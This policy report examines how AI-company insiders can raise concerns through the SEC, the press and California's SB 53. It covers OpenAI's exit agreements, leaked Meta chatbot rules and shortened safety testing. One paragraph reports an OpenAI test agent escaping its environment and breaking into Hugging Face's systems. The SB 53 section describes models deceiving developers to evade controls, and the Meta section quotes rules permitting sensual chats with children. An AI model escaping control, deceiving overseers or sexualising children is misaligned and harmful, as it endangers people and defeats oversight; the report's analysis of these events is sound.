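Grassley pursued that point. On 19 and 29 July his staff asked OpenAI for records, and on 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman with three questions to answer by 15 August. He asked whether OpenAI had rewritten the agreements, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. If the contracts required consent, OpenAI should have had records of such requests, and a lack of requests would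 also have been revealing. A week later two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, sent OpenAI questions about its protection of whistleblowers, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to Grassley.

Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The agency told Legal Dive that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. Two and a half years later, the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. It investigates in private, so it may have declined the case or closed it, or it may still be working on it. The complaint has probably not led to a fine yet, because a fine would normally have become public.

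### What the SEC can act on

The complaint relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The SEC has also punished companies merely for writing such agreements. Legal Dive gives two examples from 2023: a $225,000 fine for Monolith Resources, whose separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards, and a $10 million fine for the investment firm D. E. Shaw, which barred employees from disclosing confidential information without an exception for the SEC. Both resemble terms that OpenAI allegedly used, and Monolith, like OpenAI, was privately held. OpenAI's main defence in the press was that it had never taken anyone's equity, but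 this would not have answered a complaint about what the agreements said. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, and companies keep writing such agreements because they still work.

Dodd-Frank also rewards informants. If original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the informant can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Bullock and Arnold report that awards had reached more than $2.2 billion for more than 444 people by 2025. The average is about $5 million, though a few very large awards raise it. The reward for a complaint about contracts alone would probably be smaller. An informant would receive nothing from a fine like Monolith's, which is below the threshold. A fine like D. E. Shaw's would bring between $1 million and $3 million, about as much as Kokotajlo risked, and the informant might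 wait years for it.

An informant who wants an award can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer, and doesn't have to reveal their identity to the SEC until it is ready to pay. An employer that dismisses someone for reporting to the SEC may have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited these remedies to people who had reported to the SEC, so someone who has told only a manager or a newspaper cannot use them.

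These are strong protections by the standards of American law, but the SEC exists to protect investors. It can act on a dangerous model only if the company misled investors about it or obstructed someone who wanted to report a securities violation. The evaluator in Case A, whose employer skipped safety tests it had promised to run, might be able to claim that the company misled investors. A lawyer would have to argue that the published framework was a statement to investors, that it was false, and that a reasonable investor would have cared. Fraud rules also cover sales of private shares, but a listed company makes many more formal statements that could turn out to be false. Anthropic is now listed, and OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing in June 2026 (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

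The evaluator in Case B has nothing comparable to report, because the company told no lies and kept its promises. If the employment contract made no exception for reports to the SEC, the evaluator could complain to the SEC about that. The SEC might then fine the company over the contract while the model stayed on the market.

In July 2024, the day before its story on the SEC letter, the *Post* reported employees' claims that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its new model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners". The safety allegation reached the public through journalists. The published letter to the SEC was about contracts, but in an attempt to connect them to safety, it cited a presidential order that told federal agencies to reduce the risks of AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

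### Telling the press first

An insider can use both routes, but the order affects whether the SEC will pay. A whistleblower known in court as John Doe gave journalists information about misconduct at a large company. The SEC read the news reports, opened an investigation and won its case. A congressional committee contacted Doe within days of the disclosure, and the SEC in the following months. Doe cooperated with interviews but did not file the official form until more than eleven months after the SEC's first contact. The agency refused him an award because he had not come forward voluntarily, which under its rules means before an authority asks.

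The appeals court in Washington largely agreed. In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rogers (2026) held that the agency had denied the award because Doe failed to tell the SEC in time, not because he told the press. He could have told the SEC first, or both at once. But the court sent back his request for an exemption because the SEC had dismissed it in a footnote without addressing its past exceptions. Kohn, who represented the OpenAI complainants, argued the case for Doe.

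The SEC has denied awards to others on similar grounds. Investment Executive describes an employee who lost an award after telling a media outlet that the company was misleading investors. In a case before another appeals court, the SEC argues that a tip does not qualify if an earlier news story prompted the investigation, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC’s Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*. Schepis (2025) argues that such denials undermine the purpose of the Dodd-Frank Act. They seem harsh on people who had never heard of the programme when they called a reporter, and AIWI's survey suggests that many AI employees know little about their options. An insider with legal advice can avoid the problem by filing the form before the story appears.

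### Frances Haugen's combination

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, used both routes in 2021. With the help of Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal organisation, she filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. She also gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them that September. In October she identified herself on television and testified before the Senate.

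Her concerns were largely about harm to users, including teenagers, and no American law clearly prohibited much of what she described. Her lawyers brought the concerns within the SEC's remit by comparing Facebook's internal research with its public statements and arguing that the company had misled investors. An evaluator in Case A could do the same if the company's own records contradicted something it had said publicly.

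Federal whistleblower law covered Haugen's reports to the SEC and Congress, but not her disclosures to the newspaper. She had already left Facebook by then, so her main legal risk was a lawsuit over the documents, and Facebook does not appear to have brought one. The SEC does not appear to have announced any case against Facebook based on her complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act both existed in draft before the *Journal* published anything, though her evidence gave legislators reasons to strengthen them. AIWI somewhat overstates her role when it credits her testimony with directly shaping both laws.

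In both cases, the visible results came from publicity. The SEC complaint mainly provided legal protection, and only for contact with the government. One of the OpenAI complainants also spoke to the *Post* and asked for anonymity out of fear of retaliation. The people who leaked exit documents to Vox had no protection except the reporter's promise not to name them, and those who had signed the agreement were risking their equity.

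### How much OpenAI's change owed to publicity

The SEC complaint cannot have caused the May 2024 changes, because the complainants filed it in June. Vox's reporting may only have sped up changes that OpenAI was already working on. Kwon told staff that the company had noticed the equity provision about a month before Vox reported it, and later said that it had been "working to fix this as quickly as possible".

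This is hard to believe in full, because that spring OpenAI's representatives were still telling departing employees to sign within seven days and warning them about their equity. The provision had existed for five years, but Altman apologised one day after the first report and the company released former staff within a week. Publicity probably accounts for nearly all of the speed of OpenAI's response and much of its substance.

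The leaked documents seem to have had an effect beyond that of the first report. After that report, OpenAI promised only not to take away vested equity. It offered to lift the ban on criticism on the day Vox published the signed papers. Those papers cast doubt on Altman's statement that he had not known, though a chief executive may sign a long document without reading every clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. His declaration supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

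Later changes are harder to attribute. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Transformer links the policy to a public row that by then included the Vox reports, the open letter, the SEC complaint and the questions from Congress. The complaint may have contributed a good deal, but it put public pressure on OpenAI only after Grassley's office passed the complaint letter to a newspaper.

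Publicity also failed to secure some measures that a regulator could have required. The complainants wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and make it tell all current and former employees that they could report to the agency in confidence. OpenAI's promises bound only OpenAI. As Bullock and Arnold point out, they did not change the law that had let it propose such contracts, so another AI company could write similar ones. But the episode helped persuade members of Congress to introduce the AI Whistleblower Protection Act a year later.

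The press route may have worked unusually well here because the coverage reached OpenAI's own employees. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company, where employees had just learned that it might take back shares they thought they owned. The executives had to face these employees at a staff meeting and could have lost any of them to a competitor. An evaluator who leaks a warning about a dangerous model could expect less support from colleagues, since delaying the model might reduce the value of their shares.

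## Two leaks of 2025: Meta's chatbot rules and OpenAI's shortened safety tests

Publicity made OpenAI release its former staff from their exit terms within a week, but leaks don't always bring such quick results. Two 2025 leaks among the 16 anonymous cases that AIWI collected drew very different responses. In August, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal chatbot rules, and a senator opened an inquiry the next day. In April, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI was giving people days instead of months to test new models for danger, but no regulator or legislator appears to have opened an inquiry in response.

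### What Meta's rules allowed

Reuters obtained a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable in the chatbots they built and trained for Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

Meta's rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. A bot could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece", but could not describe a child under 13 in terms suggesting the child was sexually desirable. Bots could also argue that Black people are "dumber than white people", and could write a false story about a royal's sexual health if they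 added that it was untrue. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

A reporter's request for comment led to the fastest correction in the affair. Reuters sent Meta questions in early August, and Meta deleted the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children before the article appeared on 14 August. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was genuine but called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which he said prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. Meta had not changed other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to release the new version.

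### Five weeks of official reactions

Counting from the day of publication, officials responded as follows.

- Day 1 (15 August 2025): Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, opened an investigation. His letter, reproduced in Senator Hawley's office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every version of the standards and records of who had changed them and why. On the same day, Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.
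- Day 4 (18 August): Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, began investigating Meta and the chatbot company Character.AI over privacy and AI-generated mental health services.
- Day 5 (19 August): A letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2025) asked Meta for its updated policies and the names of the people or teams that had to approve the original ones.
- Day 11 (25 August): Forty-four attorneys general, from 42 states and two territories by Quartz's count, wrote to 13 AI companies. They cited the Meta document and warned the companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children.
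- Day 28 (11 September): The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of chatbots on children.
- Day 35 (18 September): After a hearing at which bereaved parents testified, Hawley demanded documents from Google, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI as well, as Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) records.

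Hawley's inquiry and the letter from the attorneys general were plainly responses to the leak, but the leak did not cause everything on this list. The Texas investigation had a different focus, and the FTC's study has an older origin. Holyoak (2025) explained in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that she had urged the study after reading that chatbots had alarming exchanges with young users and that employees might have warned their companies. She cited articles from April and May 2025, not the Reuters report. Press accounts of insiders' concerns did reach a regulator, but the FTC issued its orders more than four months after the first of those articles.

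These actions also had less force than their number suggests. The FTC used its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to testify at the Senate hearing. BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* reports that Meta handed over some documents but missed the deadline for full compliance, and that Hawley raised the possibility of subpoenas. No authority appears to have penalised Meta over the document itself.

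After the leak, Meta began training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and a spokeswoman acknowledged that allowing these conversations had been a mistake, according to aggregoctt's *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*. In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to block AI characters, Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to these characters until a new version was ready. Fine Day Radio noted that a trial over harm to children from Meta's apps was due to start the following week. The leak probably explains much of the change in chatbot training but less of the suspension.

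Later events are even harder to connect to the Meta leak. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion in a settlement with 52 attorneys general. But the terms that Bansal and Hendrix (2026) describe in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* concern the design of social media, such as night-time limits and age checks, and the states had filed the case in 2023, two years before the leak. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* that New York and California enacted child-safety laws for AI in October 2026. The leaked Meta document may have helped build support for these laws, but so did lawsuits by families whose children had died.

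### The report on OpenAI's testing time

The *Financial Times* report of 11 April 2025 relied on eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They said they had only days to evaluate new models, when they would once have had several months. For GPT-4, released in 2023, testers had six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one person testing a new model, who called the change "reckless" and said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". The sources also said that OpenAI was devoting fewer resources to reducing the risks that testers found, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

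OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The answer is reasonable up to a point. A shorter test is not necessarily a worse one, because software can do in an afternoon what once took a team weeks by hand.

Two other claims in the report, both included in AIWI's summary, are more troubling. When testers had six months, they discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two. A test lasting a few days will probably miss dangers that take people that long to find, unless automation has become much better at finding them. OpenAI had also tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. Developers often keep training a model after testers receive it, which can add abilities or weaken safeguards, so a reassuring result may not apply to the version customers use.

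Within a week OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the document that describes how it tests for severe risks. The new version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The report is unlikely to have caused the change, because a company can hardly rewrite such a document in five days. OpenAI still released its new model, o3, that week. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote then that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, so the anonymous account had some support from a named organisation.

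In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the suits also accuse the company of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and refer to several whistleblowers. The *Financial Times* report may have contributed to this accusation, but the suits came eighteen months after it.

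### Why officials responded to one leak and not the other

Reuters had a document, whereas the *Financial Times* relied on testimony for its OpenAI story. Once Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, the rules' existence was not in dispute. Hawley could demand every draft of a named file, and the attorneys general could quote from reports of its contents. An official pursuing the OpenAI story would first have had to establish what had happened, with no names to call and no file to request. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Willison, 2025) also calls documents of this kind some of the best documentation of how AI systems can be expected to behave.

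An earlier story about Meta gives a rough idea of how much the document mattered. In April 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex with users, including children. The story involved the same company and the same harm, and it helped persuade an FTC commissioner that the agency should study the problem, but it did not set off a rush of official letters like the one in August. The comparison isn't clean, because the April story had also prepared officials to react to the next one. Senator Edward Markey had been writing to Meta about its chatbots since September 2023, as a letter published by his office shows.

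The kind of harm probably mattered at least as much. Anyone can see what is wrong with a chatbot flirting with an eight-year-old, and objecting to it is politically safe. Shortened testing means looking less thoroughly for dangers that may not exist, so a senator would have to explain what the tests measure and what they might have missed. The attorneys general also cited a recent failure, writing that social media had hurt children partly because "government watchdogs did not do their job fast enough" (quoted in 404 Media, 2025).

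Officials could readily pursue the Meta case under existing law. State attorneys general enforce laws against deceiving consumers, and Hawley asked in his letter whether Meta had "misled the public or regulators about its safeguards". That was an obvious question because Meta's stated policies contradicted its internal rules. By contrast, in April 2025 no American law specified how long OpenAI had to test a model, and no American agency was responsible for checking.

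The lack of a specific law is only part of the explanation, however. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its general law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists offering a product "without adequate safety testing" among the unfair practices. Its evidence on that point comes from 2024 accounts of GPT-4o's rushed tests, which allegedly lasted one week so that OpenAI could launch a day before a Google release. The state also links GPT-4o to several people who died or killed others. Florida could have made the legal argument about testing as soon as the 2024 accounts appeared, but by 2026 it could also cite these cases.

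The clearest evidence that victims matter comes from July 2026, when an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, to stop such tests until it could show that they were safe, and not to punish any employee for protected whistleblowing. Their letter relied partly on a Reuters article in which four unnamed people said that OpenAI's staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from its tests. This anonymous testimony about testing practices was much like that of April 2025, and the states used it within weeks. A leaked document is therefore not essential if an incident has already shown that the danger is real.

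The evaluator in Case A could supply a document and a legal argument but could not point to an obvious harm. The evaluator in Case B would be in much the same position as the *Financial Times*' sources. Two leaks are too few to show which of these differences matters most, and Meta's long history of disputes over children's safety may have mattered more than any of them.

### What a source gives up by going to the press

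A reporter chooses which parts of a leak to publish and what to put first. Reuters opened its story with the passage on children, and nearly all the official response concerned children. Meta deleted the passages on romance and left others that Reuters had flagged. If the person who supplied the document worried most about false medical information or racist content, the leak achieved much less for them. Reuters' choice was sensible, and a regulator might have made the same one, but the source could not insist on a different one.

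Details also change as other people repeat a story. The Reuters article gave two separate examples, one calling a child's "youthful form" a work of art and one calling a shirtless eight-year-old a masterpiece. Hawley's letter combined them into a single remark about an eight-year-old's body. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) attributed a phrase about flirting and romantic role-play to Meta's documents, but the phrase was Reuters' own description of the deleted passages. Neither error makes Meta's rules look much worse than they were, but an error of the same size in a technical claim could reverse its meaning.

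The OpenAI story lost more detail as other outlets repeated it. Its most memorable part was the contrast between months and days of testing, which Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) put in its second sentence. To judge how serious the change was, an expert would need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped, which versions it had tested and what the testers had found. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* combined the news in its headline with a "99.999999% probability" that AI will doom humanity. A tester who had hoped for a sober discussion of evaluation methods had no control over such coverage. Florida's lawyers took a quotation about GPT-4o's launch party from a summary on the website Futurism, not from the newspaper that had interviewed the employees.

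After a story is published, an anonymous source can't easily help officials who act on it. Hawley wanted to know who had approved Meta's rules and how long they had been in effect. The person who leaked them may well have known, but could not have answered without contacting the subcommittee and risking exposure. Reporters can ask a confidential source more questions, but they generally won't pass the answers to investigators. A regulator that received the same report directly could keep questioning the source in confidence for months.

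Anonymous claims are similarly hard for readers to judge. Readers could not tell how many of the eight people in the OpenAI story were employees, which models each had tested, or whether any had a quarrel with the company. An outside tester paid by the day might have a financial reason to want longer tests. The newspaper's reporters and editors presumably knew most of these answers and weighed them. But readers had to rely on the newspaper's reputation, and OpenAI could dispute the interpretation without facing a named critic.

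### What a promise of confidentiality covers

In the United States, a source can sometimes enforce a reporter's promise not to publish or otherwise reveal their name. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working on a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging records about an opposing candidate on condition that they did not name him. Editors at two newspapers overruled their reporters and printed his name, and he lost his job the same day. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that freedom of the press did not prevent him from suing, and he eventually received $200,000. His case shows that editors can override a reporter's promise and that compensation may take a decade.

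Courts can also order a journalist to name a source. The Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the Constitution gives reporters no right to refuse to testify before a grand jury. Most states have since passed shield laws, which let journalists protect their sources to varying degrees. Congress has repeatedly considered a federal shield law without passing one, which matters because a company can sue over trade secrets in federal court. Many federal courts recognise a limited privilege in civil cases, but a company can overcome it by showing that the source's identity is important to its case and that it can't find out in another way.

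California has one of the stronger shield laws. In 2004 Apple tried to find out who had given details of an unreleased product to several websites. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a state appeals court ruled that the shield law protected the sites' writers and that federal privacy law prevented Apple from obtaining their emails from the email provider. The shield law stops a judge from holding a journalist in contempt for refusing to name a source, but a defendant's right to a fair trial can outweigh it in a criminal case. British law, which applies to the London-based *Financial Times*, also protects sources unless a court finds disclosure necessary in the interests of justice, for national security or to prevent crime.

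All of these laws restrict what a court can demand from a journalist. They do not stop an employer from questioning its staff, reading their work email, checking who opened a file or dismissing the person it finds. Reality Winner, the intelligence contractor who leaked a classified report in 2017, was identified without a reporter's testimony. A news site showed the government a copy of the document to confirm it was real. An internal check then found that six people had printed it and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the news site from a work computer. A reporter who asks a company to confirm a leaked document gives it a similar chance to look for the source.

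AI makes this kind of search easier. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person, that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, staff give it the text of a news article, and it searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for the same information. It then suggests files or channels the leak could have come from and lists who had access to them. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the company has caught anyone this way. Access alone doesn't prove that someone talked, and a story with eight sources is harder to trace than a story with one, because each source may have known only part of it. But a tool like this could shorten a list of thousands of employees to a few dozen, whom the company could then question.

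The evidence that persuades officials can therefore also identify the source. Meta's standards were a working guide for staff and contractors across several products, so many people had probably seen them, but perhaps only a dozen would have opened the test records in Case A. The evaluator could protect themselves by describing the missing tests to a reporter without sharing the records, but the company could then deny the story, and an official would have little to act on.

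## California's SB 53

Until 2026, the evaluators in Case A and Case B would have struggled to find a regulator with a clear legal interest in their evidence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) changed this when it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the first American statute with whistleblower protections written for employees of AI developers. Most of it requires companies to publish or report safety information, and the rest protects employees who can tell whether that information is true.

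### Reports of violations and reports of danger

SB 53 builds on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, which bars employers in every industry from retaliating against employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of state or federal law. SB 53 gave AI developers new legal duties, and any employee can now report a breach of them.

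SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

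Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added to the Labor Code, goes further but protects fewer people. It applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

| | Report of a violation (§ 1102.5) | Report of a catastrophic risk (§ 1107.1) |
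|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| What they can report | A breach of state or federal law, including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger, whether or not it breaks a law |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
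| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A person with authority over the employee, or a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |

The list of recipients has odd gaps and unclear terms. Companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but section 1107.1 does not protect a covered employee who warns that office about a danger that breaks no law. The statute does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. An insider who copied a report to a senator, as the OpenAI complainants did in 2024, might lose protection for that part of the disclosure. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" is California's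 or the federal one. It is almost certainly California's, because the statute requires the same official to report to the state legislature every year.

It is harder to say who counts as a covered employee. A critical safety incident can be any of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death, injury or property loss;
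- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Law & AI explains that a broad reading of the statute would cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, probably after a company has dismissed someone. Companies must inform covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each one a written notice every year. A company that sent someone an individual notice would find it awkward to argue later that this person was not covered.

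### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

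The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form. A company could therefore argue that its model only repeats what a determined reader could find in a library, and its own evaluators might disagree. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin criticises this exclusion by pointing to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful and harmed people's health. A fall in the company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion.

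SB 53 protects more than its critics sometimes suggest. Section 1107.1 covers warnings about a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and the list of critical safety incidents mainly determines which employees are covered, without limiting what they can report. The San Francisco Public Press, a local non-profit newsroom, described the protection more narrowly in December 2025, reporting that it applies only if a problem has already caused injury or death, or if employees predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the newsroom that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law doesn't require that proof, only reasonable cause for the employee's belief.

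These critics are right about smaller dangers, however. An evaluator who expects a loss of control to injure a dozen people cannot rely on section 1107.1, because it requires more injuries than that. If the injuries happened, the company would have to report them, and any employee could then report the company if it didn't. Even a protected employee may not find the reasonable-cause standard very reassuring. The Institute for Law & AI worries that the standard will deter people because the harm from a new kind of model is so hard to estimate, and AIWI's survey found that many insiders already doubt their own judgement.

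### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymously reporting catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53. It must send the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and actions. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a given report.

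SB 53's internal reporting process could help with some of the problems that insiders describe. A manager can't easily bury a report that the board will see within three months. The monthly updates would also tell an employee whether the company was acting on the report, though the company needs a system that can deliver them to an anonymous employee. If the updates showed that the company was doing nothing, the employee could take that record to the Attorney General. SB 53 also lets employees go outside the company first.

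The law leaves most of the reporting channel's design to the company. It does not specify who runs the channel, so a company could assign its own lawyers, as OpenAI has done. It also does not prohibit the company from trying to identify the person who reported. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to do so, especially if only a small group has access to the channel.

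Employees may use the channel if they report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punished them.

### Contracts and retaliation claims

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts or policies to prevent covered employees from making protected reports. It also forbids contracts that stop them from reporting violations under section 1102.5. If OpenAI's old exit agreements required employees to get permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, similar terms would now be unlawful for covered employees reporting the dangers and violations that SB 53 covers. These prohibitions do not affect confidentiality agreements that keep employees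 from talking to journalists.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate and independent reasons. A similar rule covers employees who report violations under section 1102.5, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed it in 2022, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the law firm Seyfarth's guide to California employment law.

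California's SB 497, in force since 2024, can make it easier for employees to show that a report contributed to an employer's action against them. If the employer acts within 90 days of certain protected activity, the law presumes retaliation until the employer gives evidence of another reason. This presumption covers the part of the Labor Code that includes section 1102.5, but SB 53 placed section 1107.1 in a separate chapter and did not repeat the presumption there. An employee who reported only a danger that broke no law may therefore not have the presumption, though the heavy burden on the company would still apply.

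Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI shows how much an employee's legal protection depends on what they reported. California's rules would ease the problem of proof that Sayidali and colleagues see in her case, because they make the employer prove its own explanation. But a plan to allow sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. These rules could have helped her only if she had identified a law that she reasonably believed OpenAI was breaking.

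The most useful remedy may be an injunction, a court order that could stop the retaliation while the case continues. Under section 1107.1, a judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must consider the effect on other employees who might want to report. The order stays in force during an appeal. For an evaluator whose visa depends on the job, returning to work within weeks could matter more than winning damages years later.

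The fines are small. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum at $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, compared with $1 million for breaking the transparency rules. $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue for a $500 million-a-year company, and slightly less than a week's pay for the median engineer at Anthropic. The threat of a lawsuit deters companies more, because the employee could claim lost salary and perhaps lost equity, and can recover legal fees if they win.

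SB 53 is vague about what else an employee who wins a case would receive. Luskin notes that it does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, all common in whistleblower laws, and he expects lawsuits over what is available. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's note to employers, says covered employees can claim damages for any harm. Both could be right, since SB 53 leaves an employee's other remedies in place. The law also doesn't cancel arbitration agreements, in which employees agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An employee who had signed one might have to argue most of their case in private.

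Employees can also complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. Most such complaints must be filed within one year of the retaliation, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*.

### The skipped tests and the dangerous model

The evaluator in Case A has a strong position if the company is a large frontier developer. SB 53 requires such a company to follow its framework, and this company did not run the tests its framework promised. If its report on the new model implied that it had run them, the report may be a second violation. The evaluator can tell the Attorney General, another government agency or a manager, and doesn't need to know whether the model is dangerous. The Attorney General could then sue for up to $1 million per violation.

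The company has two possible defences. Its framework might be vague, because SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise. SB 53 also lets the company change its framework and gives it 30 days to publish a material change with a justification, so the company could claim it dropped the tests before the release. An evaluator who didn't know about the change would probably still have had reasonable cause to report a violation, and so would be protected even if the Attorney General had no case.

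In Case B the company has broken no law, so the evaluator needs the protection of section 1107.1. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities is almost certainly a covered employee, but the law may not cover the type of attack. It lists the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not the danger that it could help someone plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, however many people might die. It also leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs.

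If the danger is biological, the evaluator cannot say how many people it would reach, but the law requires no precise estimate, and a biological attack could easily injure more than 50. Managers' disagreement would not make the evaluator's belief unreasonable, though the company would surely point to it in court. The evaluator could probably report to the Attorney General or a federal authority and be protected from retaliation. No earlier California whistleblower law protected an AI employee who reported a danger that broke no law.

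### Contractors, smaller dangers and journalists

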